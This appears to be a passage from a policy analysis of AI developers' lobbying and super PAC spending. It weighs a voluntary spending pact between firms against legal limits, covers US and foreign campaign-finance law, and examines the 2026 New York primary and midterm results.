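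Suppose an office spends 20 of its 100 weekly staff hours on AI, and a lobbyist does 10 hours of AI work for the office, such as writing a speech the legislator was going to give anyway. If the office's priorities stay the same, it moves about 8 of its own hours from AI to other subjects, so AI gains about 2. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying is usually more like a matching grant, which the recipient can use only by putting in its own resources. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, and the legislator tells an aide to drop other work and develop it. If the lobbyist matches every hour the office spends on AI, and the office responds by moving 10 more hours to the subject, AI gets 60 hours of work, 30 from each, and everything else falls from 80 hours to 70.

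On this theory, rival developers rarely lobby the same office. Each equips its own allies and decides whom to lobby mostly independently of the other. If so, a firm would have little reason to lobby less just because its rival did. The results can still cancel out, since two offices may work harder on opposite amendments to the same bill, and both will have taken time from other subjects to do it. As an exception, Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change minds when a legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. A close vote on preemption would meet all three conditions.

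They themselves object that the help goes to causes whose backers can afford lobbyists, which shifts legislators' attention towards those causes even if no legislator ever acts against his or her convictions. Some recent help on AI has come from one side of a dispute. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that about a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that lobby for preemption. The aides probably learned something useful, but they heard it from firms that wanted a particular result. Anthropic seems to have gone further and drafted a bill, which leaked in October 2026 and drew a backlash, according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

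These theories concern dealings with legislators, so they justify registered lobbying much better than super PAC spending. Hall and Deardorff suspect that campaign gifts matter mainly as a sign of shared aims or as a way to get a phone call returned, and that a few hundred dollars may be enough for either purpose. A pact that covered only election spending would preserve nearly all of the information and staff work that lobbyists provide.

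### Shared and contested issues

Developers often want the same thing, and on those issues their spending supports the same side. Lobbying reports list topics but not positions, so working out where the firms agree also requires their public statements. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published proposals of five developers. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) describes the aims of the two election networks, and Axios listed the topics in the companies' filings for the second quarter of 2026. The table combines these sources with the disputes described earlier.

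| Issue | What the companies have said or done | Shared or contested |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power and permits | OpenAI lobbied on infrastructure, Meta on energy infrastructure | Probably shared |
| Copyright | OpenAI lobbied on it | Probably shared |
| Government purchasing | Anthropic lobbied on defence procurement | Shared interest in bigger budgets, rivalry over contracts |
| Children's safety online | Both election networks favour protections; Meta lobbied on the subject | Partly shared |
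| Whistleblower protection | Anthropic and OpenAI both want it made mandatory across the industry | Shared by these two |
| Outside audits | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accept them; Meta's proposals leave them out | Contested in the details |
| Review before release | Anthropic wants an agency that can block a model; Microsoft has proposed licences; Google prefers that developers certify themselves; Meta rejects review | Contested |
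| Preemption | Anthropic opposes it unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal; OpenAI treats state laws as steps towards a national standard | Contested |
| Liability | OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills in Illinois | Contested |
| Chip export controls | Anthropic wants them tighter; Nvidia lobbies on them too | Probably a developer against a chipmaker |

The entries for power and copyright are inferred from the developers' self-interest. Every developer needs electricity and trains on published work, and none is known to be lobbying against access to either. Export controls would be hard to cover in a pact among developers, because the company with the most sales at stake is a supplier that would not be a party to it.

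AI developers can agree on a policy in principle and still disagree over its details. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reported that OpenAI had endorsed mandatory third-party audits in Illinois. But The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with the other big firms over a Massachusetts bill proposing that large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months.

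Companies' positions also change quickly. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies that voluntarily let the federal government test their models should get liability protection and exemption from some state rules in return (Insurance Journal, 2025). By July 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was calling state laws a route to a national standard, an approach he named "reverse federalism" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). In September, he called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state bills until Congress passed those rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Stan contrasted this with the money that OpenAI's president had given to a network seeking to override the states (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*).

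Later that month the heads of the AI companies briefly seemed to agree about regulation. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) found that OpenAI was still the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic was sceptical of them. Critics feared the talks would let the industry police itself. A pact that listed the contested issues would need frequent revision.

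### Free-riding on shared causes

When a law would help every developer, lobbying for it is a public good for the industry because each firm benefits whether or not it paid. Suppose five developers would each gain $100 million from a law that speeds up permits for data centres. Their chance of getting it is their total spending divided by the sum of that spending and $25 million, where the $25 million represents local opposition and legislators' tendency to do nothing.

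A firm that considers only its own gain stops spending once another dollar brings it less than a dollar. The five firms reach that point after spending $25 million together, which gives them a 50 percent chance of success. If they share the cost equally, each nets $45 million on average. The group does best by spending about $87 million, which raises the chance to 78 percent and each firm's average net to about $60 million. They therefore need an agreement to spend more, a purpose that trade associations partly serve.

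If a general cap halved the $25 million, the chance of success would fall to a third and each firm would net about $31 million. The firms' gain may not benefit society as a whole, since looser permits may harm people who live near data centres, and those people may spend money to fight them. But none of this is waste that the developers could avoid by agreeing among themselves.

This argument is compatible with a pact that covers only contested issues. Firms couldn't check a dollar limit on contested lobbying, because lobbying reports don't split spending by subject, but they could check a promise not to lobby on a named bill at all. But such a promise would deprive legislators of the developers' knowledge on the bills where the developers disagree most and hearing both sides helps most.

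### Correcting an imbalance

In February 2026, Anthropic presented its first gift to Public First Action as a response to the "vast resources" that had gone to political groups on the other side, and wrote that few organised efforts existed to mobilise people who understood what was at stake (Anthropic, 2026). It also cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Its claim about the other side's money was fair at the time, since Leading the Future was already well funded.

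Anthropic (2026) confirmed the second $20 million on July 21. By then it had gone beyond asking for transparency and wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that broke the rules, and slow or block models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. It had argued in February that its policies were not for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That argument is not conclusive, since a rule that binds every large developer is easiest on a firm that already follows it, but a company can believe in a rule that also benefits it.

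Leading the Future objects to the number of state laws. States introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026), and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have frozen state rules. The industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. An early advertisement against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, republished from NPR. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish their safeguards.

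The two networks are closer than their advertising suggests. CNBC found that Leading the Future supported the final version of the RAISE Act, after the governor persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting rules and penalties. The group spent about $8 million against Bores largely because he wanted a tougher version. Public First Action's leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Much of the dispute is about how strong a federal law must be before it overrides the states. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft offered to preempt state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic wanted a "rigorous" federal law before Congress blocks state laws (Miami Herald,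 *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting*, 2026).

If either side is right that its spending makes up for a disadvantage, agreeing to a pact would mean conceding on policy. Suppose one side spends $50 million for a new law and the other spends $25 million against it, and inertia again counts as $25 million of opposition. The law has a 50 percent chance. If both sides halve their spending, the chance falls to 40 percent because the inertia remains. Without inertia, equal percentage cuts would not change the odds. A donor who thinks the law would prevent a catastrophe won't accept that loss to save $25 million.

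Inaction can favour different sides on different issues. If Congress does nothing, state laws stand, so mutual restraint in Washington would help Anthropic on preemption but hurt its campaign for new federal safety rules. A pact that covered both might help and hurt each side about equally, but neither could be sure of that before signing. Limiting the pact to contested issues wouldn't solve this, because those are the issues on which each side thinks it would lose most by staying silent. If the firms could agree on how strong a federal law should be, they would have less reason to spend against each other.

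### Warning other politicians

Election spending can also influence politicians who were not in the race. Leading the Future promised in its launch statement to oppose policies it considered harmful "and those who support that agenda" (*AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, Georgia CEO, 2025). Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation. She thought a major aim of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates, and that whichever side won would use its victories as a threat.

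If that is right, the cost per politician could be low. An $8 million campaign against one candidate that led 40 other politicians to soften their positions would cost $200,000 for each of the 40. The campaign might work even if the candidate won, because the candidate would still have spent months answering attacks, and other politicians may want to avoid that.

The evidence for this is mostly an analogy with cryptocurrency. CNBC notes that after the crypto network Fairshake's spending in 2024, a major bill on stablecoins, digital coins whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar, became law. That sequence doesn't show that Congress passed the law out of fear of Fairshake. Fairshake also faced no comparable network on the other side, whereas a politician attacked by Leading the Future can hope for help from Public First. The attacks on Bores seem mainly to have raised his profile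 before the vote, according to NPR, though he lost. Threats can also bring in money for the other side. In June 2026 Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against the rival network's campaigns, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Fundraisers have an interest in giving that explanation, but it is plausible.

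Deterrence may be the easiest of these benefits to bargain over. Both networks could stop attacking candidates for their positions on AI and still lobby, publish research and support their allies. Limiting spending alone would not be enough, however, because unspent money also deters politicians, and members of Congress can see the super PACs' balances in public filings. The network that politicians fear more would also have more to give up in such a deal.

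OpenAI and Anthropic could not make this bargain by themselves. The money on OpenAI's side comes from its president personally, and Anthropic says that Public First Action may not use either of its gifts to influence an election. If both companies promised not to fund attacks on candidates, very little would change. Anthropic's gifts may still help the nonprofit's election spending indirectly, since they pay for work that it might otherwise have funded with money it can spend on elections.

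## The case that limits should come from law and not from the firms

Groups that campaign for stricter rules on political money also think AI companies spend too much on influence, but they object that the money moves policy towards whoever has the most of it, not that it is wasted. Campaign Legal Center argues that when an industry's largest firms dominate the debate over how to regulate it, everyone else's concerns count for less. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their own area. When Leading the Future launched, Lisa Gilbert, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said the crypto industry had taught other tech companies that political spending "pays off in lax regulation". In April 2026, Alix Fraser of Issue One accused tech companies of using their money to shape laws and "overpower voters".

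These critics argue that a pact among developers would help the firms without solving the public's problem. In the earlier two-firm example, the pact saves the developers a combined $40 million, but the public gets the same law as it would without the pact.

### What a pact would leave in place

Firms that agreed to spend less would keep their access to lawmakers. A senator will meet a company worth close to $1 trillion whether it spends $2 million or $6 million a year on lobbyists, and the company will still know more about its models than the senator's staff do.

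Other donors would also be free to keep spending. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, a quarter of all those registered in Washington. Their clients came from almost every sector. The six large firms in Issue One's count had 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, less than a tenth as many, and some of those worked on other subjects.

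A further drawback of a pact limited to contested issues is that it would stop the firms from spending against each other but leave them free to spend on shared aims, which the public often opposes. Residents who oppose a data centre would still face all the developers at once. Legislators would also lose the second opinion a rival developer can give on a bill.

The last objection is that negotiating a pact could help firms coordinate their policy positions. To list the bills a pact covers, they would have to tell each other where they stand, and each revision of the list would be a chance to settle on a common position. Even if antitrust law allowed such talks, they would take place in private. Mike Tanglis of Public Citizen, quoted in Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), recalled lobbyists for Wall Street and Silicon Valley insisting that outsiders could not understand their industries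 and should let them handle regulation. "That didn't work out well," he said. Conservatives make a related complaint. Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, calls big business "the father of the regulations". This objection is more speculative than the others, and trade associations already give competitors a place to agree on policy, so a pact might add little to their ability to coordinate.

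### The firms' likely reply

Developers could answer that a pact would help some outsiders. Suppose two developers each spend $25 million on rival versions of a bill worth $100 million to the winner, and a consumer group spends $1 million on a third version. In the lottery model, the group has a 2 percent chance of winning. If the developers cut their spending to $5 million each, the group's chance rises to 9 percent, and each developer's expected net gain rises from about $24 million to about $40 million. The group gains only if spending affects outcomes roughly as the model assumes, and only on bills where the developers would otherwise outspend it.

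A pact among AI developers could make a law less likely, even though it would not rule one out and could lapse when one takes effect. Industries often point to their own codes of conduct as a reason for governments not to act, and AI developers might do the same.

The best argument for limits agreed between the firms is that Congress can't pass the law that reformers want. The First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies, so firms may promise each other limits that Congress may not impose.

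### Why Congress cannot simply cap the spending

*United States v. Harriss* (1954) is the main Supreme Court case on lobbying. A 1946 law required people paid to influence legislation to register and report the money, and the government prosecuted a cotton trader and several others for failing to do so. The Court read the law narrowly, as covering paid, direct contact with members of Congress, and upheld it, reasoning that legislators cannot look into every pressure on them and are entitled to know who is paying for it. The Court stressed that Congress had not tried to prohibit lobbying and had asked only for "a modicum of information". The law contained no spending limits, so the Court didn't rule on them. But the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and Congress has never capped what a company may spend on lobbying.

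After Watergate, Congress limited both what people could give to election candidates and what they could spend independently to support them. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on gifts because a large gift can buy a favour, and because a donor who gives less can still show support. It struck down the limits on independent spending because almost every way of reaching a large audience costs money, so limiting spending limits speech, and because a candidate has less reason to return a favour for an advertisement the candidate did not arrange.

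The Court also rejected two other reasons for limits. It called restricting some people's speech to make others relatively louder "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". It held that the government has no power to decide that political spending is "wasteful, excessive, or unwise". Congress therefore may not use the firms' main reason for wanting a pact to justify a limit.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended this protection to companies. A nonprofit wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton, but federal law barred corporations from paying for such material shortly before elections. The Court held, five to four, that speech does not lose its protection because the speaker is a corporation. It overruled a 1990 decision that had let states stop corporate wealth from distorting elections, and said that gaining influence or access through independent spending is not corruption.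 A federal appeals court then applied the same reasoning to donations in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, as NOTUS explains. It held that donations that pay for independent spending cannot corrupt either, so groups that spend independently may accept donations of any size, which led to super PACs.

In the latest decision, *NRSC v. FEC* (June 30, 2026), the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Republican party committees, JD Vance and another candidate had challenged the limits. The Court had upheld them in 2001, partly to curb donors' "undue influence" on officeholders, but it has now overruled that decision. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court allows restrictions on campaign money only to prevent corruption or its appearance, and it defines corruption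 as a gift in exchange for an official act. The justices split along ideological lines, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026).

The ruling does little directly for AI donors. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a law firm note, points out that the ruling leaves in place the limits on individuals' gifts to parties and candidates and doesn't change companies' freedom to give to outside groups. The Court's reasoning matters more, because reformers' complaint about AI money is almost exactly the "undue influence" that the Court has now rejected as a ground for limits.

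Narrow limits meant to stop donors from trading gifts for government business have fared better, including a rule for municipal bond dealers. Federal contractors may not give to federal candidates, and an appeals court upheld that ban in 2015. The Supreme Court has never ruled on limits on gifts to super PACs. Maine voters capped such gifts in 2024, and supporters of the cap argue that a gift to a super PAC can buy a favour even if the super PAC's own spending is independent. A federal judge blocked the law, but The Nation (2025) reported that an appeals court had agreed to hear the case. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress and the states to treat super PACs like other political committees, which may accept no more than $5,000 a year from each donor. A ruling for either approach could end the $25 million gifts to Leading the Future, including those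 from individuals, whom a pact among companies would not bind.

### Limits in Canada and the United Kingdom

Other democracies have decided the question differently. A Canadian law limited outside groups to C$150,000 on election advertising nationally during a campaign, and C$3,000 in any one district. Stephen Harper, who then led a conservative advocacy group and later became prime minister, challenged it. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the limits restricted free expression but upheld them six to three. It held that Parliament may stop the wealthy from dominating an election so that voters can hear from everyone, an aim the U.S. Supreme Court had called foreign to the First Amendment. The dissenters objected that the limits were too low for a group to reach voters effectively across the country.

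Canada has since raised its national limit to several hundred thousand dollars and extended the rules to the months before a scheduled election. By contrast, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million on a single House primary. In some contest models, a cap can raise total spending, but under limits like Canada's, replacing the AI networks' money would take hundreds of new donors.

The United Kingdom bans political advertising on television and radio, and limits non-party groups to spending several hundred thousand pounds nationally in the year before a general election. Its limits have to respect free expression. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British law that stopped people outside a candidate's campaign from spending more than £5 to support or oppose the candidate, and Parliament raised the limit to £500.

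These laws bind every donor, and a regulator enforces them, so nobody has to trust a rival's promise. Under either system, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have financed large election campaigns, but they could have lobbied as they do now, because neither country caps what companies spend on lobbying.

### Disclosure and independence

In a September 2026 study, Campaign Legal Center recommends stronger disclosure rules, better enforcement of the requirement that outside groups act independently of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending. Only the last conflicts with the Court's rulings. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that secret money is not an inevitable result of *Citizens United*, which upheld donor disclosure by eight votes to one. In *NRSC*, the Court treated disclosure as part of the reason limits were unnecessary.

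The main proposal is the DISCLOSE Act. The 2026 version would require super PACs, advocacy nonprofits, companies and others that spend more than $10,000 on elections to name donors who gave more than $10,000, according to the *DISCLOSE Act of 2026 One Pager* (2026) from Senator Whitehouse's office. The same document says election spending from undisclosed sources rose from less than $5 million in 2006 to more than $1.9 billion in 2024. Such a law would probably reveal who gave Public First Action the $30 million or more whose source was not public in April.

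It can also be hard to trace who gave money and what it bought. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that Perplexity, an AI search company and federal contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two of Leading the Future's super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, hid what they were buying by paying through shell companies. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes to act on a complaint, and no party may hold more than three of its six seats, so it often deadlocks.

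The Court protects outside spending on the assumption that candidates do not arrange it, so enforcing that independence has a firm constitutional basis. The rule matters on both sides of the AI fight. Transformer reports that a watchdog group raised concerns about possible coordination between Alex Bores's campaign and a super PAC that supported him.

Disclosure doesn't reduce spending by itself, but it would help firms police a pact, since each could see more of what its rivals gave. Requiring lobbyists to report their positions on bills would help even more, because current filings list only subjects.

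### Public financing

Public financing does not limit spending by outside groups. *Buckley* allowed the government to offer candidates public funds if they agree to limit their own spending, but the agreement has to be voluntary, and most well-funded presidential candidates now turn the money down.

Arizona tried to go further by giving publicly funded candidates extra money when opponents or outside groups outspent them. An attack by a super PAC would then have brought the candidate more public money to respond, making the attack less worthwhile. The Supreme Court struck this down in 2011 as a burden on the people whose spending triggered the payments.

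Matching small donations avoids that problem because the payment does not depend on what anyone else spends. An earlier House reform bill, H.R. 1, would have given candidates who accepted its conditions six public dollars for each dollar they raised in small gifts. A House candidate who raised $500,000 this way would have had $3.5 million in total. That is less than half of what Leading the Future spent against Bores, but enough to answer many of the attacks. These programmes need steady funding to keep up with the cost of campaigns. The Nation reported in late 2025 that no candidate for governor in Maine, which has such a programme, had pledged to use it.

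### Taxes on lobbying

American companies can deduct most business expenses from their taxable profits, but not spending on lobbying Congress, elections or advertising to the public about legislation. They also cannot deduct the part of their trade association dues that pays for lobbying. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, $6 million of lobbying costs a profitable firm $1.26 million more than $6 million of engineers' salaries. The rule matters less to a developer that makes a loss and pays no tax. Congress could tighten it, since firms can still deduct the cost of most contacts with agency staff about regulations.

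In *Cammarano v. United States* (1959), the Supreme Court upheld a rule denying tax deductions for spending to influence legislation. The case was brought by alcohol distributors who had paid for publicity against ballot measures. The Court said they were free to campaign but had to do it with their own money.

A special tax on lobbying would go further. In a plan that Elizabeth Warren set out in *Excessive Lobbying Tax* during her presidential campaign, companies and trade groups would pay 35 percent on lobbying between $500,000 and $1 million a year, 60 percent between $1 million and $5 million, and 75 percent above that. A firm that spent $6 million would owe

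0.35 × $0.5m + 0.60 × $4m + 0.75 × $1m = $3.325 million,

or about 55 cents for each dollar of lobbying.

Warren later put the tax into a Senate bill, the *Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act* (2022), which expired when that Congress ended two weeks later. The bill charges the tax each quarter, using thresholds a quarter the size of the annual ones. The firm would owe $3.325 million only if it spread its $6 million evenly over the year. If it spent it all in one quarter, during a fight over a single bill, it would owe $4.2 million. The table applies the bill's rates to Issue One's figures for the second quarter of 2026, in millions of dollars.

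| Firm | Lobbying | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Alphabet | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Microsoft | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 0.6 |

These bills assume that nobody cut back, and Warren hoped that firms would. In the lottery model, a flat 75 percent tax would lead each developer in the earlier example to cut its lobbying from $25 million to $14.3 million. Each would pay $10.7 million in tax, so its total cost would still be $25 million. The tax would turn part of the waste into public revenue but save the firms nothing, so they have no reason to welcome it as they might a pact. Rates that rise with spending would also shift the odds somewhat towards the smaller spender, because the larger one would pay more tax on its last dollar.

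The bill would spend the revenue on agencies that face heavy lobbying over their rules, a new public advocate, and the offices that do research for Congress. It would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until 1995. Legislators would then depend less on company lobbyists for information and staff work.

The tax's main weakness is that companies could shift their spending to channels it doesn't cover. It would not apply to gifts to super PACs, and the bill exempts most nonprofits, though not trade associations with businesses as members. But the bill treats companies under common ownership as a single firm, so Alphabet could not lower its rate by dividing its lobbying among subsidiaries.

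Americans for Tax Reform's *Elizabeth Warren to Impose “Lobbying Tax” on Americans Exercising their Constitutional Rights* objects that the tax would penalise people for petitioning the government. Courts might agree, because the tax would single out lobbying, and the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983. Refusing a deduction, by contrast, leaves lobbying taxed like ordinary profit. Federal law already imposes a 25 percent tax on some charities' lobbying above a set allowance, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. But that tax can be defended as a condition of a subsidy, because donors to charities get a tax deduction, and companies get no such subsidy for lobbying.

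### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and many want to change campaign finance law. The New Democrat Coalition's *New Dem Anti-Corruption Agenda* (2026) calls for the DISCLOSE Act and a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. Fred Wertheimer of the watchdog group Democracy 21 wants the House to pass H.R. 1 early in the year, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges new House majority to pass H.R. 1 democracy bill* (2026). Michael Waldman's *A New Era of Reform* (2026) also proposes curbs on gifts from government contractors, which would affect AI developers that sell to federal agencies.

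The obstacle to limits set by law is the number of votes they need. Jones and Easley (2026), in *Chuck Schumer Wants To End Citizens United*, quote the incoming Senate majority leader's count of 56 Democratic senators and 260 Democrats in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Republicans used it to block earlier versions of the DISCLOSE Act in 2010, 2012 and 2022. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. A constitutional amendment needs the same majorities and then the approval of 38 states. An amendment has some Republican support. Tom Barrett, a Republican congressman from Michigan, has proposed one that would let lawmakers set reasonable rules for money in politics, according to American Promise's *Campaign Finance Roundup May 2026 Pt 1* (2026).

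Representative Chris Deluzio wants to avoid the need for a constitutional amendment by removing the Supreme Court's jurisdiction over campaign spending, according to Common Dreams' *House Democrat Pitches New Plan to Scrap Citizens United* (2026). The limits of Congress's power to do this are unsettled, and lower courts would still have *Citizens United* as a precedent.

A lobbying tax might avoid the filibuster, because the Senate can pass some tax measures by simple majority, but it would still need the president's signature. Some legislators already limit what they accept voluntarily. End Citizens United (2026), a campaign group, counts at least 100 members of the incoming Congress who refuse money from corporate political action committees. But AI companies spend relatively little through those committees, and a candidate who refuses their money can still benefit from a super PAC's advertising.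 Unless Trump signs a reform or enough Republicans vote to override him, any new federal limit on AI money in the 2028 elections would have to be voluntary for donors.

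## Does the spending cancel out? The evidence

A spending pact would help rival developers only if their money offsets each other's. In 2026, both AI networks spent heavily on opposite sides of a race, which makes it a natural place to look for that effect.

### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

In October 2025, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act co-sponsor, entered the race to succeed the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. The Manhattan district votes heavily Democratic, so the June 2026 primary in effect chose its next representative. By February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was putting $450,000 into supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By a week before the vote, groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million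 supporting him, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

Bores lost by about 5,000 votes to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39 percent. Neither network had backed Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* notes that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supports a moratorium on new data centres. On election night he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

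Published totals for the race differ by almost $9 million, mostly because they cover different groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal filings for the news site The Intercept, gives the lowest total, $21.3 million, and covers only the two networks. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds other groups that supported Bores and puts spending at $19 million for him and $8 million against him. An NPR story republished by WYSU (2026) reports more than $29 million from AI and technology groups, and The Information reports nearly $30 million. The table lists the main outside spenders, using City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) for everyone except the two networks.

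| Group | Aim | Millions of dollars | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | 8.1 | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans |
| Public First, through Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | about 13 | Mostly the Public First nonprofit |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | 3.5 | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | about 0.3 | Mostly one Anthropic employee |
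| Nuestro PAC | Against Lasher | more than 3 | Other PACs, one with money from Eric Schmidt's fund |
| Stand for New York | For Lasher | 10 | Michael Bloomberg |

Public First's $13 million is Sledge's total minus Leading the Future's share. Stan gives a figure of about $15 million for Public First, perhaps because it includes some of its allies' money. The first four rows add up to about $25 million. Rogelberg's total is $2 million higher, and late spending could explain the difference, since City & State last updated its list three days before the vote. Adding Nuestro PAC, which got some of its money indirectly from a fund of Google's former chief executive, brings the total close to $30 million.

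So the side with about 70 percent of the AI money lost. That is weak evidence that money doesn't work, because even in the lottery model a side with 70 percent of the spending loses three times in ten. There was also money from outside the AI groups. Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, for whom Lasher had worked, put in $10 million, more than Leading the Future spent. Outside groups working for Lasher or against Bores spent about $18 million, and those on the other side spent $19 million to $22 million. By that count the two sides were nearly even, and a close result is about what one would expect. Lasher was also the favourite, according to Rogelberg, and a third well-known candidate, Jack Schlossberg, drew votes that might have gone to either Lasher or Bores.

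Some safety advocates think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also took Leading the Future's failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat. The rise in the polls is some evidence for this view, but a little-known legislator who received $19 million in support would probably have risen without any backlash. Nobody knows how Bores would have done if one or both networks had stayed out.

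The networks may have had little policy at stake in the race, since both men had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Brad Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" for Public First. Both networks also hoped to influence politicians elsewhere, and the vote count can't measure that.

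### The November elections

The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and only $8.5 million in the run-up to the November general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge calculated that just 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Sledge published that figure five days before the vote, and the final share was probably somewhat higher. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reviewed the competitive races decided by the morning after the vote. Excluding money spent only on primaries, AI spending in those races comes to roughly $7 million, or about 9 percent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional seats. More than half of the $7 million went to the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading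 the Future backed the Republican, Darline Graham, with nearly $4.1 million by White's count and $4.8 million by Stan's. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Stan cites *Fortune* magazine's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. But Democrats won both chambers that night, and Republicans without AI money lost too, so the tally doesn't show that AI money failed or that voters punished candidates for taking it. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, lists other well-funded losers, including Elon Musk's candidate in Texas and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who ran for office themselves. Public First could claim a success in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost, but the swing to the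 Democrats explains that result equally well.

The most dramatic figures mainly reflect cryptocurrency spending. In the twelve competitive races White covers, crypto and AI super PACs spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. More than $64 million of the money spent on losing campaigns was crypto money in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat anyway. The figures for the Illinois primaries in March also combine the two industries, so they call for the same caution. The Associated Press (in Fortune, 2026) reported that the industries spent nearly $20 million there and often lost, but by CNBC's count only one of Leading the Future's candidates, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost a primary anywhere.

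That count makes the networks look very successful. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in eleven races, and only Bores lost. On election night, White's *Election results* listed 88 seats where crypto or AI super PACs had spent money in the primaries, and the super PACs had got what they wanted in 80.

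These win rates reflect how the groups choose candidates more than the effect of their money. Kovacevich notes that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. White calls this "back the winners," a strategy in which a group earns goodwill and improves its record by giving modest sums to near-certain winners. A network that picked safe incumbents and then spent nothing would have almost the same win rate.

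### How often the networks opposed each other

In late June, The Information reported that the rival networks were not opposing each other in any other race. Kovacevich also told Rogelberg that New York's 12th district was the only place so far where both sides of the AI dispute had fought over the same seat, and he thought it was unlikely to happen again.

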